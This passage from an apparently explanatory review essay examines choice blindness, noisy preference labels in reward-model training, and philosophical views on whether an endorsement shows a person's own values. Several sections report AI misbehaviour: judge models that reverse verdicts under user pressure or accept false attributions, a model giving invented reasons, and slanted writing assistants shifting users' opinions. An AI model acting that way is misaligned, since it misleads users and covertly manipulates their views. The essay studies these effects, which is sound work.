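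In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar inconsistencies in two public datasets where people had given scores instead of choosing between responses. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other dataset, where people scored how harmful requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another with much the same meaning. In 17% of 281 comparisons between requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points.

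The greeting is a poor test of anyone's values because it offers hardly anything to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and say that the person probably had no preference to report. They also think that people have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Carelessness could also explain the inconsistencies, but they reply that these persist among people who pass attention checks.

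These inconsistencies may not cancel out when developers average many ratings. People who scored more consistently also rated the requests about 13 points more harmful, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. However, the link between consistency and severity could arise partly because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It's therefore unclear whether removing the least consistent raters brings the majority verdict closer to what people value.

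### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To find out how much wrong labels matter, Wu flipped a random share of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, so that the rejected response counted as the chosen one. He trained two kinds of reward model on the result: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Gemma, with two billion. He then tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed.

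Simple arithmetic predicts much of what should happen. Count a label as +1 if it names the response the rater chose and −1 if it names the other. If a random share s of the labels is flipped, the average is

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−1) = 1 − 2s

The average label keeps 80% of its signal when 10% are flipped, 40% when 30% are flipped, and none when half are flipped.

The same factor applies when raters disagree. Suppose a share p of them prefers response A. After random flips, the share of labels favouring A is p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p), the formula that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use for noisy preferences. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

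p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

If 80% of raters prefer response A and 30% of the labels are flipped, 62% of the labels still favour A. A reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would score A 0.49 points above the other response, instead of 1.39 points without the flips. The other response would get a majority only if more than half of the labels were flipped.

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the chosen response the higher score. The reward margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Random flips should reduce the margin long before they reduce accuracy, and Wu found this pattern. Flipping 16.3% of labels halved the average margin for DeBERTa, and flipping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points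 with 30%.

Shen and colleagues had already reported this pattern in 2024. When they flipped 30% of the labels in the HH-RLHF dataset, their reward models kept between 79% and 93% of their best accuracy, while the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

The halving points are approximate because Wu estimated them by fitting a curve to results at five flip rates, none between 30% and 50%. If a model fit the labels perfectly, its margin would halve when 25% of them were flipped, because the factor 1 − 2s is then one half. Gemma's later halving must therefore come from how that model learned or from the fitted curve. The margin of a much larger reward model might not halve at either figure.

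#### Whether a smaller margin matters

Halving every score would leave every ranking unchanged. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a language model learns slowly if its reward model gives similar scores to the responses it is likely to produce, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. But the paper notes that developers commonly rescale the scores, which would undo a uniform halving. The damage therefore depends on whether the swapped choices change which responses score higher.

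DeBERTa trained with 10% of the labels flipped ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Part of this may be ordinary variation, because two reward models trained on slightly different data will rank some close pairs differently anyway.

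More labels can make up for random flips, but the number needed can be large. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the upper limit on the error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2s), where s is the share of labels flipped, and falls with the square root of the number of labels. With 30% of labels flipped, a developer would need about six times as many labels to get the same guarantee as with no flips, even with a training method that corrects for them.

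Wu also tested whether the reward models could pick good responses. He generated 64 responses to each of 200 requests, had each reward model choose the one it scored highest, and used the clean reward model to judge the chosen responses. When half of the labels were flipped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, as expected, because such labels contain no information. The corrupted model's own top score still rose when it had more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of two. A developer who looked only at that score would think the selection was working.

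Other experiments differ on how quickly wrong labels lower performance. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that when fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. But *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports rapid losses with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the labels without a separate reward model. *CompassDPO* (2026) also reports that this method is highly sensitive to flipped labels.

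#### Errors that aren't random

Wrong labels probably cluster on the pairs that raters find hard, so Wu compared flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins and on the 30% with the largest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. He takes this as a warning about choice blindness, which he expects to be most common when two responses are close.

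This result is hard to reconcile with *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which reports that flipping the 20% of labels with the weakest preference strength improved the reward model. The two teams may have selected different kinds of pairs. A pair can have a low preference strength because the responses are equally good, or because the original label was wrong, in which case flipping it corrects the error. Wu's human experiment doesn't show how many labels on close pairs are wrong.

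It is also unclear how many labels are wrong in HH-RLHF as a whole. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters about 63% of the time, and Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels are noise. But two people who each gave the wrong answer at random 15% of the time would agree in about 75% of cases. For them to agree only 63% of the time, each would have to be wrong about 25% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). Alternatively, the researchers and raters may have wanted different things from a response, so many of the labels they disagreed on may not be errors.

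### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, so Wu tested whether the models would also accept a choice they hadn't made. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. In the next message, Wu calmly named the rejected response as the model's choice (for example, "Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked the model to elaborate.

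Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. The test was easier than the human raters' test, because each model's original answer was still in the conversation and the model could check it against the response named in the message.

Wu then repeated the test without the models' explanations, leaving only their choices in the conversation. Acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7% for one model, DeepSeek-R1. It rose clearly in only four of the fifteen models, and six still rejected nearly every false attribution, although the abstract presents the DeepSeek-R1 result as the effect of removing a model's reasoning. The models that accepted a false attribution did so even though their actual choice was still in the conversation. Wu suggests that they had relied on matching the new message to their earlier reasoning.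 They may also have been going along with the user, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, comes closer to testing whether a model keeps track of what it was going to write. He put a random word into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he added the internal pattern for that word to the model's processing before the reply, it more often answered that the word was intended and gave an invented reason. Adding the pattern after the reply, or adding the pattern for an unrelated word, had no such effect. The answers therefore depended partly on the model's internal state before the reply.

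Open pressure had a much larger effect than calm misattribution. Wu correctly named the model's choice but told it that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models (he excluded two because of a coding error). This is not choice blindness, because Wu did not mislead the model about its choice. Giving way is not always a mistake, since many of the pairs were close, but a judge that changes its verdict whenever a user objects adds little to the user's own opinion.

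Wu's models are older than today's best, and some weaknesses of earlier judges have faded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no clear bias in the 2026 language models it tested towards whichever response came first, or towards one that most people supposedly preferred. But *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models on 14 judging tasks and found that none consistently withstood pressure or consistently changed its verdicts for the better. It adds that most language models used as judges give a single verdict and probably never face an objection, so this weakness matters more where people can appeal a decision, as in content moderation, than in ordinary preference labelling.

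## How much an endorsement tells an observer

When a person endorses an answer, an observer gains some evidence that the answer is hers. This evidence is stronger the more likely she would have been to object to an answer that wasn't hers, and if she would have accepted any answer, her endorsement is no evidence at all. The choice-blindness experiments measured how often people accept swapped answers, so an observer can use them to roughly estimate how much evidence an endorsement provides.

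### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. For an endorsement, it is

likelihood ratio = (share of their own answers that people accept) / (share of swapped answers that people accept)

If the ratio is 1, people accept their own answers and false ones equally often, so an endorsement can't help an observer tell them apart. If it is 10, people accept their own answers ten times as often.

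Most of the experiments don't report how often people reject their own answers, so the ratios in the table assume that they never do. In the moral survey, for example, people corrected 47.2% of the reversals and accepted the other 52.8%, so the ratio is 1/0.528, or about 1.9. None of the researchers calculated these ratios themselves.

| Experiment | Reports counted | Swaps accepted | Likelihood ratio |
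|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2005 | On the spot | 87% | 1.15 |
| Moral survey, 2012 | All | 52.8% | 1.9 |
| Ratings of AI responses, 2026 | On the spot | 91% | 1.1 |
| Tübingen photographs, 2025 | On the spot | 43.6% | 2.3 |
| Tübingen photographs, 2025 | All | 7% | 14 |
| Tübingen faces, 2025 | On the spot | 40.2% | 2.5 |
| Tübingen faces, 2025 | All | 26.1% | 3.8 |

Most of these ratios are low. The ratio for Wu's raters is barely above 1 (between 1.06 and 1.16, given his margin of error for the share of unreported swaps). So when a rater confirms a label, the developer learns almost nothing about whether the website recorded the right one.

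The ratio of 14 is the exception, and it applies only to an observer who can reveal the swaps and then test people's memory, as Grassi and colleagues did. An observer who hears only the original explanation has to use the ratio of 2.3. Even with the test, the ratio depends heavily on the material and falls to about 4 with black-and-white faces.

People sometimes reject their own answers. In the Tübingen memory test, participants wrongly rejected 3.3% of the unswapped photographs and 8.7% of the unswapped faces. Allowing for these mistakes hardly changes the ratio for photographs and lowers the ratio for faces from 3.8 to 3.5. In the Argentine web survey, participants chose to change about 7% of their unaltered answers and 45% of the altered ones, so the ratio is 0.93/0.55, or 1.7, instead of the 1.8 that the simpler calculation gives. Assuming that people never reject their own answers makes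 endorsements look slightly more informative than they are.

A bigger problem is that an average ratio may describe hardly anyone. Of the 41 people in the photograph experiment, eight objected to every swap on the spot, ten objected to none, and the other 23 objected to about two thirds. For the ten who never objected, an endorsement during the experiment carried no information, because they explained true and false choices alike. For the eight who always objected, an endorsement was strong evidence, though catching all eight swaps doesn't prove that a person would catch every swap. Someone who catches 69% of swaps would still catch all eight about one time in twenty.

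### What the observer believed beforehand

A likelihood ratio tells an observer how far to change her mind, so the conclusion also depends on her prior, the probability she gave to the answer being genuine before she heard the endorsement. The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after the endorsement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the answer is the person's own and that somebody has reversed it. Her odds that it is genuine are 1 to 1. With the moral survey's ratio, an endorsement raises them to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 65%. If she was already 95% sure, her odds were 19 to 1 and rise to 36 to 1, or about 97%. Nearly all of her confidence in the second case comes from her prior.

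Most everyday endorsements resemble the second case, so choice blindness is not a reason to doubt every endorsement. People's questionnaires are rarely rewritten in secret, so when a woman confirms the answers on a form she filled in that morning, they are almost certainly hers.

In the moral survey, by contrast, participants explained two reversed answers for each genuine one and accepted about half of the reversals, so an observer who believed every endorsement would have been wrong about half the time.

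Tampering can also become common by accident. Suppose a bug like the one in UltraFeedback reversed half the labels on a rating website, and the website showed each rater the recorded choice and asked for reasons. With the ratio for Wu's raters, an accepted label would have about a 52% chance of being correct.

An observer can't assume tampering is rare when a system profits from it. If the system altered nine answers in ten, an accepted answer would have only a 17% chance of being genuine, given the moral survey's ratio. The ratio would probably be lower too. Experimenters usually fix their swaps in advance or choose them at random, but a system that tracked people's objections could stop making the alterations they notice and make more of the ones they miss. The share of false answers that people accept would then rise towards 100%, and the ratio would fall towards 1, even among people who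 would have caught half of an experimenter's swaps.

Objections are usually stronger evidence than endorsements. In the Argentine web survey, people were about six times as likely to change an altered answer as an unaltered one. But how much an objection tells an observer also depends on how many answers are false. If only 5% were false, three quarters of the answers people asked to change would still be their own, because genuine answers would far outnumber false ones.

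### Recognising an answer and holding a value

These ratios measure how well people recognise an earlier answer, and a person can recognise an answer perfectly without caring about it. The highest ratio in the table comes from people who were only guessing which photographs others had rated higher.

Even a genuine answer may not last. When ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, they repeated their choice only 68% of the time, although nobody had altered anything. An observer who knew that a label was genuine would therefore still have had about a one in three chance of getting a different answer or a tie three days later.

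An observer can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that someone who accepts an altered rating has given up her view. She may have a steady opinion of a face, or of a tax, and not remember whether she marked it 6 or 7. In the experiment with likeability ratings, people recalled their exact score for fewer than half of the faces that nobody had tampered with.

An observer who wants to know what a person values has to ask whether the person's answer is their own, and then how well it reflects a settled view. Even a genuine endorsement may not reflect one. Choice-blindness experiments can help with the first question, and asking the person again over weeks or months is better for the second.

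### Endorsements given after writing with an assistant

The same ratio doesn't work for co-writing, because people have no earlier answer to recognise. The useful comparison is with what they would have said without the assistant, and a randomised experiment can make that comparison for a group.

Let p₁ be the share of people who endorse a view after using the assistant, and p₀ the share who endorse it without one. At most p₀ of the people with an assistant would have endorsed the view anyway. The remaining p₁ − p₀ would not, so the share of assisted endorsements that would not have occurred otherwise is at least

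(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 45% of people who wrote with the supportive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote alone. The formula gives 10/45, or about 22%, so at least two of every nine people who endorsed social media after using this assistant would not have done so without it. This estimate is quite uncertain because of the size of the groups, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 33%.

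The 22% is a minimum because the assistant may also have put some people off. If its enthusiasm irritated 5% of participants into withholding an endorsement they would otherwise have given, then 15% must have endorsed because of the assistant to produce the same totals, and the share rises to a third. The 22% also counts people who noticed the slant, whose endorsements were not fully manufactured.

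For the critical assistant, Jakesch and colleagues report the average shift in attitudes but not the share of participants who called social media bad. If opinions follow a bell curve and the assistant moved everyone equally, that share would rise from 33% in the control group to about 40%, and at least 18% of the assisted endorsements would not have occurred without the assistant. This rough estimate is not a result of the experiment, but it is reasonable because the same method predicts 43% for the supportive assistant, close to the actual 45%.

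Average shifts can be misleading without such an assumption. Suppose that the shift of nearly half a point in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment came from half the participants moving up one point, and that a 4 or a 5 counts as an endorsement. The assistant produced many new endorsements if those participants all moved from 3 to 4, but only strengthened existing ones if they all moved from 4 to 5.

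A writer's survey answer is a better guide to her opinion than the post she has just approved, so an observer who reads the post instead of asking her should discount it more. If the supportive assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, more than a third of the favourable sentences were due to the assistant.

It also matters whether an endorsement agrees with the assistant. A woman who uses the assistant that supports social media and still concludes that social media is bad for society has held her view against some pressure. Unless the suggestions provoked her into disagreeing, she would probably have said the same without them. An observer can therefore rely more on endorsements that go against the assistant, but only if the observer knows which side it favours.

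The formula also applies when people whose answers were altered state their opinions again later. In the two experiments on political attitudes by Strandberg and colleagues, about 26% and 27% of altered answers were on the opposite side of the scale a week later, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered ones. By the same calculation, at least 54% of those opinions in the first experiment, and 37% in the second, would not have appeared without the alteration. These shares are higher than the 22% for co-writing partly because few people would have crossed to the other side anyway, whereas a third endorsed social media without help.

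### Signs that an endorsement deserves more weight

A further detail about an endorsement is useful only if it is more common when the answer is genuine, or if it makes acceptance a better sign that the answer is genuine. Several details meet one of these conditions, though the evidence for some is thin.

In the moral survey, people accepted 31.4% of reversals when their original answer was at the end of the scale. This gives a ratio of 3.2, enough to raise a 50% probability to 76%. But an observer sees the recorded answer, not the original, so how much an extreme answer shows depends on how someone would have altered it. Hall and colleagues turned a 9 into the equivalent of a 1, so a strong answer still looked strong after the swap. The Argentine website placed every altered answer at 40 or 60 out of 100. An observer who knew this could have trusted any extreme answer completely, but should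 have been more suspicious of moderate ones.

In the Tübingen experiments, participants rated their confidence on a nine-point scale when they chose, before they saw a swap. Each extra point raised the odds that they reported a swap on the spot by 48% with photographs and 73% with faces. It raised the odds that they picked out the swap later by only 20% and 4%, and either increase could be due to chance. Confident people were not clearly better at remembering which pictures the computer had swapped. But they were more willing to speak up, so their silence is better evidence that nothing was swapped. Confidence stated after a swap is less useful. Argentine participants were only about six points less confident in altered answers than in comparable genuine ones, and Hall and colleagues mention that missing a swap had no effect on confidence in an earlier experiment with jam and tea.

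**Familiar subjects.** Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment by Somerville and McGowan in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and caught about 85% of the swaps, which gives a ratio of nearly 7. Familiarity may also make politically engaged people better at catching swaps, but the Swedish evidence is mixed, and the Argentine results suggest that it matters which issues a person follows. Money seems to help less than this kind of interest. Grassi and colleagues told half of their photograph participants that right answers would improve their chances in a raffle for €50 coupons, and this did not clearly increase the number of swaps they reported.

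The French interviews, which guided people to recall how they had chosen a face, raised the ratio from 1.5 to 5 if every kind of detection is counted. If only on-the-spot reports are counted, the ratio rose from 1.1 to 1.5. To get the larger increase, an observer also has to ask people afterwards whether anything seemed wrong.

An observer can ask the question again without showing the recorded answer. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, asking again a few minutes later helped little, because most people who had accepted a false answer were still on its side. The second reply then had a ratio of only 1.2 or 1.3. After a week, many had moved back toward their original answers, and the ratio was about 2.1 in the first experiment and 1.8 in the second. Combined with the original acceptance, the reply after a week gives a ratio of about 4, roughly twice that of the acceptance alone.

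### Signs that add little

Fluent reasons can falsely reassure an observer that an endorsement is genuine. People in the moral survey argued as clearly for reversed answers as for their own, and Wu found that justifications written after unreported swaps were about as long as ordinary ones and took about as much time to write. If people defend false answers as fluently as true ones, fluency has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

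The content of the reasons can be more revealing, at least when the observer can compare both answers. After a swap, only 21% of the justifications by Wu's raters clearly fitted the response on the page. He doesn't give the figure for unswapped trials. If ordinary justifications were just as often too vague to place (35.5%) and all the others fitted the response on the page, a specific, fitting reason would be about three times as likely without a swap as after one. A vague reason would be equally likely either way, so it wouldn't help the observer. Looking at the content would not have helped in the moral survey either, because most people there argued specifically for the reversed position.

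Self-rated conviction did not predict who noticed the swaps in the moral survey, and most people who missed every swap in the original face experiment believed that they would notice one. Asking people whether they could be fooled is therefore a poor way to find out, since their answers mainly reflect their opinion of themselves.

For co-writing, the equivalent is a feeling of control. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could edit the text, which they could do whether or not the suggestions had changed what they thought. Nobody has compared how often influenced and uninfluenced people feel this way, so the exact ratio is unknown. Trust in the tool is no better as a warning sign. Even when the assistant contradicted people's own views, only 15% of them told Jakesch and colleagues that it lacked knowledge or expertise.

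## Whether an endorsement with a hidden cause is still the person's own

If a friend changes a woman's mind over dinner, her new opinion is poor evidence of what she thought that morning, but it is still her opinion. Whether an endorsement reports a view the person already held is therefore a separate question from whether it has authority, meaning that other people should treat it as her view even if it is new. The likelihood ratios concern only the first question. A manufactured endorsement fails as a report because the person would not have given it without the intervention. It could still have authority, depending on what makes an attitude a person's own.

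In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the philosopher John Christman asks how citizens can make a government legitimate by endorsing its principles. Psychologists have shown that people often misjudge their own motives, so citizens may lack what he calls epistemic authority, which belongs to whoever is best placed to know a settled truth. He argues that they can still have normative authority. People may be wrong about what moves them, he writes, but "you always get to speak for yourself on such matters". Someone who defends an opinion in public commits herself to it and makes it hers, even if she is mistaken about where it came from.

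Taken alone, this would give authority to the people in the moral survey who defended reversed answers about surveillance. But Christman also requires citizens to be fairly consistent. They may be torn or openly change their minds, but they may not express one view and then the opposite a moment later without admitting the conflict. The survey participants seem to break this rule, though Christman has in mind contradictions that a person could easily notice, and the experimenters had hidden this one by altering the record.

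### Frankfurt on identifying with a desire

Harry Frankfurt holds that an attitude's origin doesn't matter if the person now identifies with it. His essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. When someone wants a particular desire to move her to act, she has what he calls a second-order volition, and by forming it she identifies with that desire.

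Frankfurt compares three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. One hates his addiction and identifies with his desire to stop, so he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. Another doesn't care which of his desires wins. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks this willing addict has made the desire his own and takes the drug of his own free will. In a footnote, he supposes that the man became an addict through "the deliberate and calculated work of another". In that case, he says, the addict and the person who made him one may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug.

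Frankfurt later wrote that if someone wholeheartedly supports his own desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way", as long as the desire fits reasonably well with the rest of his mind (quoted in Alfred Mele's *Moral Responsibility*, 2025).

Frankfurt was writing about desires that lead to action, so his account has to be extended somewhat to cover survey answers. A person who accepts a reversed answer and argues for it for a minute probably hasn't identified with it in his sense. In the Swedish experiments on political attitudes, more than half of the accepted answers were no longer on the false side a week later, which suggests that they never fitted well with people's other opinions. But if someone still held the new opinion after a week and was glad to vote on it, it could count as their own. So could the opinion of a writer who came to favour standardised testing with an assistant's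 help and connected it to her ideas about fairness.

Frankfurt's standard for identifying with a desire is low, because he allows people to form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought. Identifying with a desire is therefore not the same as reflectively endorsing it. Insoo Hyun's *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999) raises the deeper objection that higher-order desires may themselves come from indoctrination and manipulation. If somebody could secretly give a man both a craving and a wish to have it, his enthusiasm for the craving would be a result of the manipulation and would not show that the craving was his own.

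Frankfurt's footnote is also about responsibility. It may be fair to hold the willing addict responsible for taking the drug, but a friend who wants to know what the addict values doesn't have to rely on an enthusiasm that somebody else engineered.

### Mele and Christman on how an attitude arose

Mele argues that a person's history can affect whether she is responsible for what she does. In one of his examples, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Manipulators secretly give her a ruthless killer's values overnight, and she acts on them the next morning. She may be wholehearted about what she does, but Mele expects most readers to be somewhat inclined to say that she isn't responsible.

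He proposes that a person is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, which she neither agreed to nor was responsible for, changed them suddenly and radically.
4. The new values either leave her unable to choose otherwise, or leave her able to do so only through other values that the manipulators also supplied.

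Choice blindness and co-writing fall far short of Mele's conditions for excusing someone. An average shift of half a point on a five-point scale is not a radical change, and participants kept the rest of their values, which they could use to reject the new opinion. But this doesn't show that the new opinion was their own, because Mele claims only that his conditions are enough to excuse someone, not that they are necessary.

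Two more of Mele's examples suggest that it might also matter whether the person would have acted the same way without the manipulation. Mickey is a nice little boy, too young to have a settled character. Manipulators secretly give him a little rascal's values, and he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, partly because he would probably not have done it otherwise. Phil is a kind man who believes that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief while he sleeps, and the next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends. Mele doubts that most readers would deny him credit.

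Phil's manipulators changed what he believed about himself, but he would presumably have helped with the house anyway. Mickey would probably not have been unkind without the hidden influence on him. So in these cases a hidden cause matters more when it changes what the person does. The definition of a manufactured endorsement makes the same distinction.

Christman has a different test, for autonomy rather than responsibility. He asks whether a person would disavow an attitude if she learned how it had developed. He imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, which she has forgotten. If she would reject her devotion on learning this, she isn't autonomous with respect to it. But someone who thinks his parents were too strict may still be content with the character they gave him.

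Christman's later test concerns a person's attitude to her opinion once she knows its history, not her attitude to the history itself. Under his 1991 version, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a desire failed if the person had resisted its development, or would have resisted had she paid attention to it. Suppose a writer is furious to learn that a company slanted her assistant, but still agrees with what she wrote. She passes the later test, but fails the 1991 version if she would have resisted the influence at the time.

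She may pass Christman's test too easily. She fails only if she is deeply alienated from the opinion, meaning that she feels constricted by it and wants to repudiate it. Michael Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that this condition excludes only extreme cases and doesn't adequately address the large area between wholehearted support and deep alienation. Many opinions about standardised testing or social media fall within that area. Hardly anyone would be repelled by having become slightly more favourable to social media, but many people might say, "I suppose I don't really think that." For opinions, it is better to ask the milder question of whether she would withdraw her answer if she knew how it came about.

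Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous unless something challenges that presumption. This would spare people from having to justify every opinion. But if someone formed an opinion with an assistant she did not know was slanted, that opinion would presumably be open to challenge.

### Preferences that did not exist beforehand

All these accounts apply most easily to someone who already has an attitude. Psychologists who think people construct many preferences when asked can reply that the person may have had no earlier view to contradict, or only one formed seconds before, as with a choice between two strangers' faces.

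In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran (2026) apply this idea to AI. They review evidence that choices change preferences most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants, through practical goals and long-term commitments, to abstract values. A person may form her opinion of a petrol tax on the spot but have cared about the climate for years. Even with no earlier opinion of the tax for comparison, an observer could ask whether the new opinion fits her older commitments.

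This reply doesn't cover the people in the moral survey who restored their exact ratings, because they remembered their earlier answers and wanted them back.

It also does not follow that anyone may construct a preference for somebody else. Whoever arranges a question has more influence over a person who has no opinion on it. Kanwal and Tran require more than her approval of the result. They want AI systems to influence people's values only in ways that keep those values coherent, reflectively endorsed and grounded in knowledge, while protecting people from manipulation and strengthening their ability to act under uncertainty. A manufactured endorsement of coherent values could meet some of these requirements and still fail the one about manipulation.

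### What disclosure takes away

Choice blindness gives people a false belief about their own past. Once the experimenter explains the trick, that belief is gone, and a participant with no other reason for her new opinion should drop it. But she may still find the arguments she invented for it convincing. Nobody has tested how often people go back to their first answer.

A writing assistant selects the considerations a person sees while she makes up her mind, and it doesn't need to misinform her about her past. If it suggests that a standard test gives every pupil the same questions, that is still true after she learns that somebody instructed the assistant to favour testing.

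She may still falsely believe that the suggestions were a fair sample of what there was to say. Disclosure corrects this belief but doesn't supply what the assistant left out. A juror who learns that she has heard only the prosecution knows that she should be careful, but she doesn't know what the defence would have said. So it is not very surprising that in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the assistant's bias didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes.

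#### Two ways to read the surviving shift

On a favourable reading, these participants passed Christman's test. They learned that the assistant was biased and kept their opinions anyway, much as someone might accept the effects of a strict upbringing. *Beyond History*, an article on autonomy, supports this reading with a distinction it credits to Mele, that a person may be autonomous in continuing to hold an attitude even if she wasn't autonomous in acquiring it.

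On the opposite reading, the result shows that the test doesn't work, because the assistant has already influenced the woman's judgment. She checks her opinion of testing against the arguments she can recall, and the assistant supplied many of them, so the opinion seems sound to her. Her approval would then be another effect of the intervention rather than an independent check on it.

Christman anticipates this problem by requiring that the reflection itself be free of factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves people unable to question what they have learned. The assistant's average effect was modest and the writers could still think of objections, so it did not guarantee a result. By this standard their reflection was not distorted, which favours the first reading. But Christman's examples are severe, and he admits that the condition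 needs refining because everyone's self-reflection is distorted in systematic ways. Someone who is shown half the arguments can still think for herself, but she is more likely to reach one conclusion.

The experiment also didn't meet the conditions of his test. In his 2009 version, which Quante quotes, a person has to reflect at length, under a variety of conditions, on an accurate account of how her attitude arose. The participants learned that the tool was biased and answered a survey in the same session. Nobody told them how far it had moved people on average, and most denied that it had influenced them. Someone who believes that the bias had no effect on her is relying on a false history of her opinion, in which she reached it by herself.

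Researchers could come closer to the test by randomly assigning people to assistants that favour opposite sides. They could then tell people how much the assistants shifted opinions on average, show them the arguments they had missed, and ask a week later whether they stood by their answers. If the two groups' opinions converged, the gap between them had depended largely on what each group hadn't considered. If the groups stayed apart, the assistants had probably also affected how people weighed the other side's arguments.

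Even then, members of both groups might sincerely stand by what they thought. This need not be a problem for Christman, who accepts that people reach different values by different routes and that all of these values can be their own. It is more of a problem for the proposal that an AI system may change people's values so long as they endorse the change on reflection. If people would endorse the change whichever way the system pushed them, their endorsement is no reason to prefer one direction, and whoever controls the system chooses the direction.

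Christman's test asks what a person would think if she reflected, not what she did think. A review of his book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that other people can then, in principle, judge in her place. This makes the test riskier if nobody carries it out. A company could decide, without asking its users, that they would not object to a change in their opinions if they knew about it.

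### The argument that endorsement cannot anchor values

Some people may conclude from all this that endorsement cannot anchor values, in other words that nobody should settle what a person values, or what an AI system should do for her, by what she endorses. No single paper in this literature sets out the argument in full, but a reasonable version goes like this:

1. Hidden interventions can lead people to endorse answers they would not otherwise have endorsed.
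2. Often, neither the people themselves nor an observer can tell these endorsements from others.
3. Reflection doesn't solve the problem, because people also produce sincere reasons for the false answers.
4. So an endorsement, even a reflective one, doesn't show what a person values.
5. Only something that shows what a person values can anchor her values.
6. So endorsement cannot anchor values.

The experiments provide good evidence for the first premise and fair evidence for the second, but the third goes well beyond them. Participants explained their answers for a minute or two, usually to a stranger and without hearing the other side. Giving reasons on request differs from considering a question, because a person who has to defend an answer looks for support rather than objections. The long French interviews suggest that a different kind of attention can help people, though they concerned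 memory for faces, not values. Nobody has tested whether a hidden intervention can produce endorsements that survive weeks of thought, opposing arguments and a full account of what happened.

The fourth step also generalizes from some people to everyone. Some participants in the moral survey accepted no reversals, and the average shift in the co-writing experiments may have come from a minority of participants.

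An endorsement can be wrong and still be evidence of what a person thinks. In choice blindness experiments, researchers can call a swapped answer false only because they trust the participant's original choice, which is also an endorsement. The co-writing experiments likewise rely on what people in the control group said they thought. If endorsements showed nothing, these experiments could not have shown that anyone's endorsement was wrong.

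The word "anchor" in the fifth premise is ambiguous. If endorsements matter as evidence of values that exist independently of them, manipulation makes them less accurate, and better measurement may help. Christman instead holds that a value has no authority over a person unless she can embrace it herself, so her endorsement is partly what makes the value valid for her. Showing that she misreports her past opinions doesn't refute this view. But manipulation is more serious on this view, because someone who can manufacture her endorsement can supply one of the conditions for the value's authority.

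The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that an endorsement cannot anchor values if the party relying on it secretly controls what the person remembers or considers.

### Education, friendship and a single assistant

Ordinary life also shapes opinions without people noticing. Children take on values from parents and teachers before they are able to judge those values, and few adults could say which friend first made them care about music or distrust the police. If an opinion with a hidden cause could not be a person's own, hardly anyone would have an opinion of their own. Kanwal and Tran point out that some institutions shape preferences on purpose and regard this as a duty. Schools teach fairness and tolerance, for example, and public health campaigns try to make people want to give up smoking. The Lund team is similarly accepting of influence when it suggests that participants were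 being flexible.

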